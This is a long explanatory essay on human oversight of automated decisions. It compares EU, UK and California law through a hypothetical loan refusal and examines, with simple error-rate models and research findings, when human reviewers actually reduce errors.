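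In the Uber judgment, the company did have reviewers, but the court found it hadn't proved that they did more than rubber-stamp the software's findings. A company that wants credit for human involvement therefore needs to be able to show who the reviewers were and what they did.

In a simpler and more recent Uber case, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 in 2026 for automatically deactivating drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, and the investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed. According to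 Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. The two sides disagree about whether a human took part, which adequate records should have settled.

In March 2025 the Dutch authority also consulted on guidance for meaningful human intervention, with questions for organisations about their people, technology, processes and governance. The regulator recognises that a qualified reviewer with full authority may still be unable to intervene meaningfully, because of time pressure or a screen that leaves out information the reviewer needs. A test that covers these conditions is closer to how reviewing works than a test of authority alone, but it is harder for a court to apply. A judge can check who had authority by reading a job description,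 but would need much more evidence to establish whether a clerk had enough time.

### The UK's move from prohibition to permission

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it on 5 February 2026 with Articles 22A to 22D, which come from the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Under the new articles, a company can generally make significant decisions by software alone if it provides safeguards. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of this as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

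The law still restricts automated decisions in two ways. A company needs explicit consent, or a legal or contractual need combined with a substantial public interest, to automate a significant decision using sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. It also can't justify an automated decision by relying on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes the law approves in advance. Neither restriction is likely to affect Dana's lender.

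As safeguards, the company must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), says that the information must be about the person's own case and not a repeat of the privacy notice. A loan applicant might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified. The company has a month to respond to a challenge, and up to two more if the request is complex, so Dana could wait three months for an answer about her van.

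The safeguards apply only if the decision had "no meaningful human involvement". The law doesn't define this phrase, but it requires companies to consider how far the decision depended on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The ICO sets out a draft test in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should have the discretion and authority to change the outcome, and should be competent, with enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. They should also take account of the data and factors behind the decision while their view can still affect the result.

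The ICO wants all of this to happen in every case. Spot checks don't make a process meaningfully human, because decisions about some people are never checked. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count either. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful human involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and an HR manager reviews the record and issues a warning. The ICO doesn't consider human involvement meaningful when a bank's software raises customers' credit limits and a person looks only if a customer complains.

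The bank's complaints process would be human *intervention*, which the ICO distinguishes from human *involvement*. Involvement comes before the decision takes effect and determines whether the rules apply, while intervention comes afterwards, at the person's request, and is something the rules require. The ICO expects both kinds of reviewer to have much the same authority and training. It also tells organisations to check how often reviewers reverse decisions after a challenge, since frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system. This is sensible advice, and one of the few places where the guidance treats reviewers as a source of evidence about the software.

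The test isn't final. The ICO consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May 2026. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed the guidance as forthcoming, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations saying that particular kinds of case do or don't have meaningful human involvement. The official notes to the Act present this power as a way to keep the law clear as technology changes. Ministers could use it to make the test stricter or to declare a weak form of review sufficient.

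The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence them, so an override button that nobody ever presses would probably be enough to avoid that label. The police can withhold the safeguards when, for example, informing a suspect would obstruct an inquiry. A person must then reconsider the decision as soon as practicable and play a meaningful part in doing so, though the suspect, who has to rely on this review, may never hear about it.

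### California's definition

California's privacy regulator defines human involvement in its rules, which it finalised in July 2025. The duties on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement.

For human involvement to count, the person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A clerk who has full authority but never looks beyond the score fails this test, as does an expert analyst whose manager doesn't allow overrides.

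California goes slightly further than the ICO's draft by asking reviewers to consider other relevant information as well as the data behind the decision. This could matter for Dana, because the data behind her decision is wrong. But a reviewer can only analyse information that somebody has collected, and her landlord's letter isn't in the file.

An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for instance by producing a score that a person uses as a key factor. The regulator dropped this provision in 2025 after businesses objected. A bank that has a loan officer read every file would have had to comply under the draft, but it falls outside the final rules.

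### Dana's refusal under each law

Suppose Dana's lender could handle refusals in three ways. It could keep sending them out automatically, have a clerk click "confirm" on each one without reading the file, or have a trained reviewer read each file, with the power to approve the loan. The table shows whether each set of rules would cover her refusal in each case.

| Before the refusal takes effect | GDPR Article 22 | UK Articles 22A to 22D | California's rules | AI Act's high-risk rules |
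|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody looks at it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clerk clicks "confirm" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A trained reviewer reads the file | No | No | No | Yes |

In the EU, the lender would need an exception to refuse Dana automatically. It would probably argue that the loan contract requires an instant decision, which is debatable because banks made loans for centuries without instant decisions. It would then have to give her an explanation and a human review on request. If the lender bought a finished score from the provider instead of running the model itself, the provider might also be making an automated decision, because a score of 17% always leads to a refusal.

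In the UK, the lender must offer the four safeguards, so Dana gets roughly the same help as she would in the EU. The main difference is that the lender no longer needs an exception to justify automating the decision.

California's privacy law exempts data that a federal financial privacy law already covers, so data from most consumer loans is exempt. Dana's loan is for a work van, so her data may not be. In that case, the lender would have to tell her beforehand that it uses the technology, explain the decision if she asks, and let her opt out. It could refuse the opt-out if it let her appeal to a human with the power to overturn the decision.

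The bottom row has an odd result for Dana. If a trained reviewer reads her file and misses the mistake, these data protection rules no longer entitle her to an explanation or a second look. If she suspects an error, she can still use her general rights to see her data and have it corrected. Applicants with estimates between 5% and 15% already lack the same entitlements, because the lender refers them to staff. Someone whom staff refuse at 12% therefore has fewer rights to challenge the result than Dana has at 17%.

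### Why a reviewer doesn't take a system outside the AI Act

The last column differs because the AI Act, as the Commission's draft guidelines interpret it, classifies a system mainly by its use rather than by who makes the final decision. The exception for preparatory work wouldn't help Dana's lender, because the Act always treats a system with a listed use as high-risk if it profiles people, and profiling is almost all the scoring model does.

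A lender can satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR without satisfying Article 14 of the AI Act, or the reverse, because Article 22 is about individual decisions and Article 14 is about the system. A system with a good dashboard and a stop button might comply with Article 14 while sending out hundreds of solely automated refusals every morning. Article 22 would apply to each refusal, because the person watching the dashboard doesn't weigh anyone's case. A lender whose staff read every file would be outside Article 22, but the system's provider would still have to make sure that staff could interpret the system's output and override it.

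The two articles also cover different points of intervention. Under data protection law, a person can count as involved only if they look at the individual case before the decision takes effect, while review on request counts as a safeguard. Testing before launch, live monitoring and yearly audits are neither involvement nor a safeguard, although Article 14 covers some of that work. Article 14 gives Dana no right she can invoke, but Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, even if a human made the decision.

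### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

When human involvement exempts a company from some legal duties, the company has a reason to overstate that involvement. Suppose Dana's lender refuses 1,000 people a month. If a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each file, the work takes 250 hours. If the lender leaves refusals to the software and 3% of those refused ask for a review, at 40 minutes each, the reviews take 20 hours, plus the time needed to write explanations. If a clerk spends ten seconds clicking "confirm" on each refusal, the work takes less than three hours, and the lender can say that a human makes every decision.

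The clerk's click doesn't satisfy any of the legal tests, but someone has to discover that the clerk did nothing more. Dana gets the same refusal letter whether or not the clerk read her file. If the lender tells her that a person decided, she has little reason to think she has any rights to use, and she may never complain to the regulator.

The UK reform probably weakens the incentive to claim that a person made the decision. When automation was unlawful without an exception, a company unsure whether an exception applied had a strong reason to make that claim. Now it can admit to automating and offer the safeguards. The remaining benefit of a nominal reviewer is avoiding explanations and challenges, which is smaller, though not trivial for a company that would rather not explain its model. The SCHUFA ruling also weakens the incentive in the EU, because a credit agency can't point to a bank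 clerk as the decision-maker if the bank nearly always follows the score.

Campaigners have proposed removing the threshold. Before Parliament passed the UK reform, delli Santi's *Briefing* (2025) for the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group recommended extending the rights in Article 22 to partly automated decisions. A lender then couldn't avoid these duties by adding a clerk, and regulators wouldn't have to work out what the clerk was thinking. But the rights would cover a great many ordinary decisions that involve a score somewhere, and a company that had paid for careful human review would owe the same explanations as one that had automated everything. In Dana's case the wider coverage seems justified, because she needs to know about the missed payment whoever refused her. Parliament didn't adopt the proposal.

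Much now depends on how the threshold is enforced. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its 2027 joint enforcement action, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* (2026). Inspectors could ask employers for records of reviewers' time per case, training and overrides, which would expose most reviews that took only ten seconds. A reviewer who opens every file, understands the score, has full authority and still nearly always agrees would be harder to assess. That reviewer passes the legal tests but might be catching all of the system's errors or none of them.

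## When a reviewer should help, in theory

A reviewer who overrides a yes-or-no decision either corrects a wrong output or makes a right one wrong. Whether review reduces errors overall depends on how often the reviewer does each and how many outputs were wrong to begin with.

Call the system's error rate e. The reviewer corrects a wrong output with probability d and overturns a right one with probability f. The errors left at the end are those the reviewer missed, e(1 − d), plus those the reviewer introduced, (1 − e)f:

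final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review helps only if it removes more errors than it adds, so ed must be greater than (1 − e)f. Dividing both sides by ef gives:

d/f > (1 − e)/e

The right-hand side is the odds that an output is correct. If a system is correct nine times out of ten, the odds are 9 to 1, and the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one.

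Suppose a reviewer catches half of all wrong outputs (d = 0.5) and overturns only 3% of right ones (f = 0.03). These invented figures give a d/f ratio of nearly 17, which seems fairly good.

| System's error rate | d/f must exceed | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 12.4% |
| 10% | 9 | 7.7% |
| 5% | 19 | 5.35% |
| 2% | 49 | 3.94% |

Suppose a reviewer catches half of a system's errors and overturns 3% of its correct outputs. If the system errs 10% of the time, review cuts the error rate to 7.7%. At a system error rate of 2%, the same reviewer nearly doubles it to 3.94%, because out of 10,000 outputs, review corrects 100 of the 200 errors but adds 294 new ones. This reviewer breaks even at a system error rate of about 5.7%.

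In-Mind's article *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of a diagnostic system that is right 90% of the time and doctors who are right 80% of the time. Suppose the diagnosis is a yes or no, the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to the system's, and the doctor's view always prevails. Then d is 0.8 and f is 0.2, so d/f is 4, but it must exceed 9 for review to reduce errors. The error rate therefore rises from the system's 10% to the doctors' 20%. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still help, but only by overriding it selectively.

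### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

A deployer can also choose which outputs the reviewer sees. If software flags 500 of the same 10,000 cases as doubtful, including 100 of the 200 errors, the error rate among flagged cases is 20%, so d/f only has to exceed 4. The reviewer corrects 50 of the 100 wrong outputs and overturns 12 of the 400 right ones. The 50 errors the reviewer misses, the 12 the reviewer introduces and the 100 that were never flagged add up to 162. Without any review there would be 200 errors. If the reviewer saw every case, there would be 394, and the reviewer would have twenty times as many cases to check.

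Review helps only if flagged outputs are more likely than average to be wrong. If the deployer picked 500 cases at random, they would contain about 10 errors, and review would leave about 210 errors in total, slightly more than with no review. With this reviewer, review reduces errors only if at least 29 of the 500 flagged outputs are wrong.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to choose which cases a person reviews, called conformal prediction. The system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a probability fixed in advance. If the set has one answer, the decision goes ahead automatically. If it has several, a person chooses among them. For a loan, a set containing both "approve" and "refuse" would go to staff.

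Selective review still misses confident mistakes like Dana's refusal, which would be among the 100 errors that nobody looked at.

### When one error is worse than the other

The calculation so far treats all errors as equally bad. If a wrong output that stands does harm M, and overturning a right output does harm F, review is worthwhile only if:

d/f > (1 − e)/e × F/M

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the best threshold for someone checking AI-assisted work as a version of the right-hand side that also counts the benefits of correct calls.

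Suppose Dana's lender has a reviewer look at 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong. The reviewer reverses 50 wrong refusals and 27 correct ones. Suppose also that the lender makes an average of £300 from each customer it should have accepted and loses an average of £1,500 on each one it should have refused. It then gains £15,000 and loses £40,500, a net loss of £25,500 before it pays the reviewer, so it would be better off without the review.

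Someone who thinks a wrong refusal does five times as much harm as a bad loan would want the review until the share of wrong refusals fell to about 1.2%. This is a decent argument for making review compulsory, because the lender doesn't bear most of the harm from a wrong refusal. But it requires somebody to specify how much worse one error is than the other, and the AI Act doesn't include that comparison.

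### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that every case has a right answer, which is doubtful when an official decides whether a claimant's hardship is "exceptional". It also averages over all cases, so it can show fewer total errors even when errors about self-employed applicants rise. It leaves out delay and wages.

Reviewers can also help by sharing what they learn. A reviewer who notices that many refused applicants have taken career breaks, and tells the provider, may do far more good than one who overrides a few refusals. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) argues that oversight depends on this kind of exchange among the professionals who use a system, its developers and the people affected, and that looking only at one person and one machine misses it. Banks also worries that professionals who get confident answers from software will stop asking each other for advice.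 In the formula, exchanges among these groups lower e for all applicants, including those whose files no reviewer opens.

The most serious omission is that d and f are fixed, when d probably depends on which errors are left. Suppose a system errs in 10% of cases. Half of the errors are mix-ups in credit files, and the reviewer catches 90% of those. The other half come from the model's treatment of career breaks, and the reviewer catches 10% of those, so d is 0.5 overall. If the lender then fixes the file mix-ups, the system's error rate halves to 5%, but d drops to 0.1 because only the career-break errors remain. With f still at 3%, the error rate after review falls only from 7.7% to 7.35%, and the lender would now do better without the reviewer, with an error rate of 5%.

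### Why reviewers may catch fewer errors as systems improve

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, saw much of this problem in chemical plants and aircraft cockpits long before anyone applied it to loans. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she explained that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. This removes the easy parts of the job and leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of hard tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate.

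People struggle to keep watching for rare failures. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little was happening. An alarm can detect failures instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators log readings doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

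Skills also fade without use. An operator who has spent years monitoring may have lost the skill to run the process by hand, but will have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge thought the automated plants of the time were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Lenders may face the same problem when the last loan officers who assessed applications without a score retire.

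Bainbridge's best-known irony is that organisations install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge concluded that the "human monitor has been given an impossible task". The computer can weigh more factors than the operator, and faster, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, it is unclear why it should be good enough to judge the computer's decisions.

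Bainbridge's word "impossible" is too strong for loan reviews. People can check a system that outperforms them if they have information it lacks. Dana's reviewer can see that a missed payment is under another person's name without being better than the model at predicting defaults. Bainbridge's argument also applies better to someone who watches a dashboard all day than to someone who reads one file after another.

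But rare errors are a problem for file readers too. A reviewer who reads 30 files a day sees three wrong outputs a day if the system errs 10% of the time, but only one about every seven weeks if it errs once in 1,000 cases. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to turn attention elsewhere when a system performs well, and that a long run without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call learned carelessness. Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, likewise argue that checking for errors after the fact fails when a system is highly reliable.

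Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator, and designing systems to fail obviously. The last of her ironies is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person. A lender that buys a better model to save on staff may therefore have to spend more on training its reviewers.

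### Signal detection: seeing errors and acting on them

A reviewer might miss an error because they see nothing wrong, or because they have doubts but let the output stand. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) separates these reasons using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily the reviewer reports an error, given some evidence of one.

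In a simple model, each file raises some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, who overrides the AI's output when that suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong outputs raise more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the two overlap considerably. Lowering the threshold therefore makes the reviewer override more wrong outputs and more correct ones, so d and f both rise. Raising d without raising f requires greater sensitivity, meaning that the reviewer gets better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones.

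This distinction affects what reviewers should do as systems improve. In the textbook version of the theory, a reviewer's suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right outputs and one for wrong ones. For the reviewer with d = 0.5 and f = 0.03, the peaks are about 1.9 standard deviations apart. That reviewer can change the threshold, and when the system's error rate is 2%, minimising errors means requiring much stronger suspicion before overturning an output. The reviewer then catches only 13% of wrong outputs and overturns 0.13% of right ones. Of 200 errors in 10,000 cases, the reviewer corrects about 26 and adds about 13, leaving 187.

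So this reviewer can make things slightly better instead of much worse by overriding about 39 outputs in 10,000. To an inspector, that would look much like rubber-stamping. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) similarly concludes that, for systems that raise alerts, the best human policy is to lean towards whatever the system indicates. In the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a tendency to accept advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can worsen them when the person is more accurate.

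Some deference is therefore sensible, and telling reviewers to be more sceptical may not help. Article 14's duty on awareness of automation bias probably mainly changes how readily reviewers override the AI, so it could add as many errors as it removes. Better information, or more time to use it, would help more.

Langer and colleagues apply the same approach to unfair outputs, but for these someone first has to choose a standard of fairness. Two equally observant reviewers could flag different files if one thinks it unfair to count a career break against an applicant at all and the other objects only when the model counts it too heavily.

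### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, propose four conditions that a person needs to meet to reduce a system's risks.

The reviewer needs the power to intervene ("causal power"). Someone whose stop button doesn't work lacks it, and so does someone whose managers ignore their objections. The reviewer also needs enough information about the situation to recognise a risk and know which action would reduce it ("epistemic access"). They need agency ("self-control"), the ability to decide on an action and carry it through. Someone who is exhausted may lack it, and so may an alert person whose job is too dull for anyone to stay focused. Finally, the reviewer needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who overrides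 a university's admissions software to keep out people of colour meets the first three conditions but is worse than having no reviewer at all.

An organization can easily provide some of these and not others. Dana's lender might let its reviewer approve any loan and open any file, then set a target of 40 files an hour and pay a bonus for meeting it. The reviewer would have power and, in principle, information, but would soon tire and want to clear the queue. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for an HR manager who must find the best candidates and also oversee the hiring software for fairness.

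Reviewers may pay closer attention if they expect to have to explain their decisions. But if only overrides require a written report, a reviewer who is unsure how to justify one may let a wrong output through.

Motivation also depends on the work itself. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's marking of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's weaknesses or concentrate on borderline marks. The workshops were small and weren't designed to measure how many errors people caught, but this preference is consistent with the arithmetic of flagged cases.

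Sterz and colleagues say that effectiveness comes in degrees, but leave open how much is enough. For accuracy, the inequality sets the threshold. A rested, well-meaning reviewer with full authority and the whole file could still have a d of 0.5 and an f of 0.03, and would then raise the error rate of a system that errs 2% of the time. Sterz and colleagues could reply that this reviewer doesn't have *sufficient* information. The definition would then hold up, but nobody could tell whether its conditions were met without measuring how well the reviewer does.

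### Time, training, interface and authority

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) adopted the four conditions in its 2025 TechDispatch briefing, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. In May 2026 it turned the briefing into a self-assessment for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. Most of the measures are about working conditions, which a reviewer can't arrange alone.

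To give reviewers enough time, the EDPS proposes a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight, and breaks for people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions. It doesn't suggest a maximum number of cases, and the right number depends on the task. In its briefing, the EDPS points out that it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving than to judge whether the driver is breaking the law.

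Training should cover the system's known failures, and organisations should review the training whenever the system changes, because an update can make old lessons wrong. The checklist also tells organisations to test periodically how well people decide without the system's help, which addresses Bainbridge's worry about fading skills. The briefing adds that trainers can tell reviewers which kind of error matters more. For example, a missed breast cancer is usually worse than a false alarm, while a bank that blocks too many legitimate payments will annoy its customers.

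The interface should show the system's confidence level, explain its output in plain language, and have override buttons that are easy to reach. The briefing suggests that reviewers who have time record their own view before they see the output, so that it can't influence them. It also warns that explanations may clarify routine cases but give false confidence about unusual ones.

The job description should state that the reviewer has the authority to override the system. Staff should also be able to halt the whole system if they suspect a general fault, without fear of punishment. On the Tuesday when the data feed broke, this would have let a clerk who saw a nurse listed with no income stop all refusals, not just the nurse's.

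The checklist also recommends planting errors to keep reviewers alert. Airport security software similarly inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans and tells screeners at once whether they spotted them. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if its failure rate were artificially raised. Telling reviewers immediately which errors were planted should avoid most of that problem.

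Organisations can also use planted errors to measure d. The EDPS wants them to track error detection rates and how often reviewers override. Override frequency is of little use alone, because it mixes good overrides with bad ones. To estimate f, an organisation would have to count the recorded overrides that replaced a correct output with a wrong one, and the correct outputs that reviewers left alone.

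For high-stakes decisions, the EDPS recommends at least two independent reviewers. How much the second reviewer helps depends on whether both must agree to override the AI. Suppose each reviewer catches 50% of wrong outputs (d = 0.5) and overturns 3% of right ones (f = 0.03), and their mistakes are unrelated. If both must agree, they catch 25% of wrong outputs and overturn 0.09% of right ones. When the AI makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases, 159 final decisions are then wrong, compared with 394 under a single reviewer and about 630 if either reviewer can override alone. In practice, requiring agreement would help less than this, because two people who read the same file will often make the same mistake.

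An organisation could satisfy most of the EDPS's checklist without catching more errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* identifies this weakness in checklists generally. It presents empirical testing as the alternative, but an expensive one that organisations might have to repeat after each update or change of staff. The EDPS says its checklist isn't a formal test of compliance.

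It also says that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm shouldn't be in use until it is fixed. This is sensible, but it leaves few situations where reviewers are useful for catching errors. Checking every case helps most when a system errs often, and such a system may not be fit for use. When a system rarely errs, a reviewer has to be very good too, or check only selected cases, to help.

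### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Someone could accept all of this and still want a person involved for the sake of dignity, accountability or the right to be heard. In-Mind criticises the AI Act for focusing almost entirely on risk and neglecting other things a person might contribute, such as explaining a decision or giving people a way to contest it.

The argument from dignity is that people are owed a decision by someone who can understand what it means to them. A model can predict that Dana will default, but it can't understand what losing the van would do to her work. But giving everyone a human decision may lead to more errors. If the reviewer raises the number of errors from 200 to 394, then 194 more people get the wrong decision so that all 10,000 can have a human one, and some of them would surely prefer the software. The argument works better for a right to human review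 on request, because people can then choose whether they want it.

The right to be heard has value even when the answer doesn't change, because people can accept a bad result more easily if someone has heard their side. It can also improve accuracy if the person adds something new, as Dana would with her landlord's letter. Bainbridge's objection about checking a superior machine then applies much less, because the reviewer has better evidence than the machine had. But a patient's objections can't correct an AI diagnosis if the doctor who hears them has no authority to change it.

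Accountability doesn't obviously require a reviewer for each case. Dana can complain about the lender, or sue it, whether or not a clerk saw her file. A named person may make it easier for her to get an explanation, but can also become a convenient scapegoat.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this danger a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technological system.

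One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the core. Operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming human error. Yet managers had known for weeks about trouble with the filters where the accident began, and had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners to save money. A presidential commission found systemic problems, but still said in its report that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

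Elish argues that the operators received more blame than their level of control justified, while the designers of the control room and the managers of the plant received little. The operators did turn off the pumps, and Elish doesn't claim they were blameless.

The same thing could easily happen on a smaller scale at a lender. Suppose a newspaper discovers that the lender has wrongly refused loans to hundreds of parents who took career breaks, and that one reviewer approved all the refusals. The reviewer's name is on the letters, although the lender's analyst and the provider were better placed to find the pattern.

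Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they have the power to affect it, enough knowledge, and self-control. These are also three of their four conditions for effective oversight, so a reviewer who lacks any one of them can't reliably prevent harm and doesn't deserve the blame for it. Accountability therefore doesn't justify having a reviewer who is too rushed or ill-informed to catch errors.

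Blaming reviewers may not make them more careful. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. A company can make such people formally accountable, but they have little reason to feel responsible. The EDPS checklist instead includes investigating the root causes of each failure. For example, it would be better to ask why a controller had so many alerts than why the controller missed one.

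The same gap between appearance and control can mislead the public. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) adapt the term "greenwashing" to describe using phrases like "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without saying what the human does. They note that the phrase comes from control engineering, where sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine. Most decision systems have no such loop. After Dana's refusal is sent out, the system receives no information back.

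### Laux's case for institutionalised distrust

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, asks how to design institutions around fallible overseers. He borrows from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust partly by institutionalising distrust. Elections, courts and limits on power guard against officials who may be incompetent or self-serving, and these protections give citizens more reason to trust officials. Laux wants to apply the same approach to human overseers of AI.

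He distinguishes people who can affect a decision before it is made, such as a loan officer who is given a score, from those who can only correct it afterwards, such as an auditor or an appeals panel. Either may lack competence or have bad incentives, but the remedies differ. The loan officer may need more time and more training in lending, while the auditor may need training in statistics and protection from commercial pressure, since an auditor who hopes the lender will hire them again has a reason to be lenient.

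Laux proposes six principles, mainly for public bodies. An organisation should justify its use of AI and its form of oversight, preferably with tests of whether the oversight works, as Green also recommends. Overseers such as auditors should serve for limited periods. Important decisions should involve several people, as jury verdicts do. No institution should have too broad a remit. People should be able to challenge decisions in court. The organisation should also be open about how its oversight works, including any test results.

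These principles can conflict. Rotating auditors makes them harder to capture, but it removes them just as they come to understand the system, so Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence. Each layer of checking costs money and needs its own competent reviewers. Reviewers at several layers may also miss the same problem, and more sign-offs won't help if nobody has looked at how the model treats career breaks.

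Still, Laux's approach doesn't depend on any one reviewer being good. If the loan officer misses the error in Dana's case, Dana can appeal. An auditor may find bias in the model that the appeal didn't uncover. Laux wants trust to come from oversight that deserves it. Being open about test results could reduce trust at first if they showed that reviewers were catching 13% of errors, but applicants would better understand how useful a human check was.

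## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

Measuring how many errors a reviewer catches requires knowing which outputs are wrong. Organisations often don't know which of their own decisions are wrong, but experimenters can choose cases with known answers or plant the errors themselves. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran such an experiment on hiring and lending to test whether human oversight prevents discrimination by a discriminatory system.

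### Hiring and lending with a fair and an unfair system

For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first needed applicants whose performance they could measure, so in February 2023 they had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany do two tasks. In the hiring task, people had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. In the lending task, each person borrowed about €4.30, which tripled in value, and then chose how much to repay.

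The researchers trained models to predict who would do well, using each applicant's age, education, income and answers to a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The unfair version of each model, which they called "generic", also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair version ignored both characteristics, which lowered accuracy from just over 91% to 84.5%.

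That summer, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third saw grades from the fair system and a third saw grades from the unfair one. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had, and warned those with the unfair one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had really done.

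The professionals followed the fair system no more than the unfair one, and they didn't follow either very much. Even when the overall grades differed by two, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They earned no more than the people who had no AI, and most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the system.

This influence, though weak, was enough to pass on the unfair system's bias. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women, although 51% had said beforehand that they preferred male applicants. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared. With the unfair one, the professionals discriminated against women, and Italian applicants also lost out. The fair system didn't reduce the bias based on nationality.

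Article 14 of the AI Act relies partly on making reviewers aware that they might defer too much. These participants received an explicit warning about the unfair system but followed that system as often as the fair one.

Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and conclude that people overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences. Their results only partly support this conclusion. Personal preferences did affect choices, but by about the same amount whether people had the fair system, the unfair system or no AI. The AI seems to have neither strengthened nor weakened participants' existing prejudices.

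In interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers after the experiment, the researchers also found that professionals put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. The volunteers saw their role as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. Nobody in the experiment itself had an employer to please. The group was small, but the finding is plausible, since a loan officer is paid to follow the bank's policy. An employer that wants reviewers to override unfair outputs probably has to tell them so. The volunteers also wanted better guidance on when to override, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

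The JRC, whose full report is *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), wants organisations to rely less on individual reviewers. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the research team's summary of the study, recommends continuously monitoring the decisions people make with AI and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

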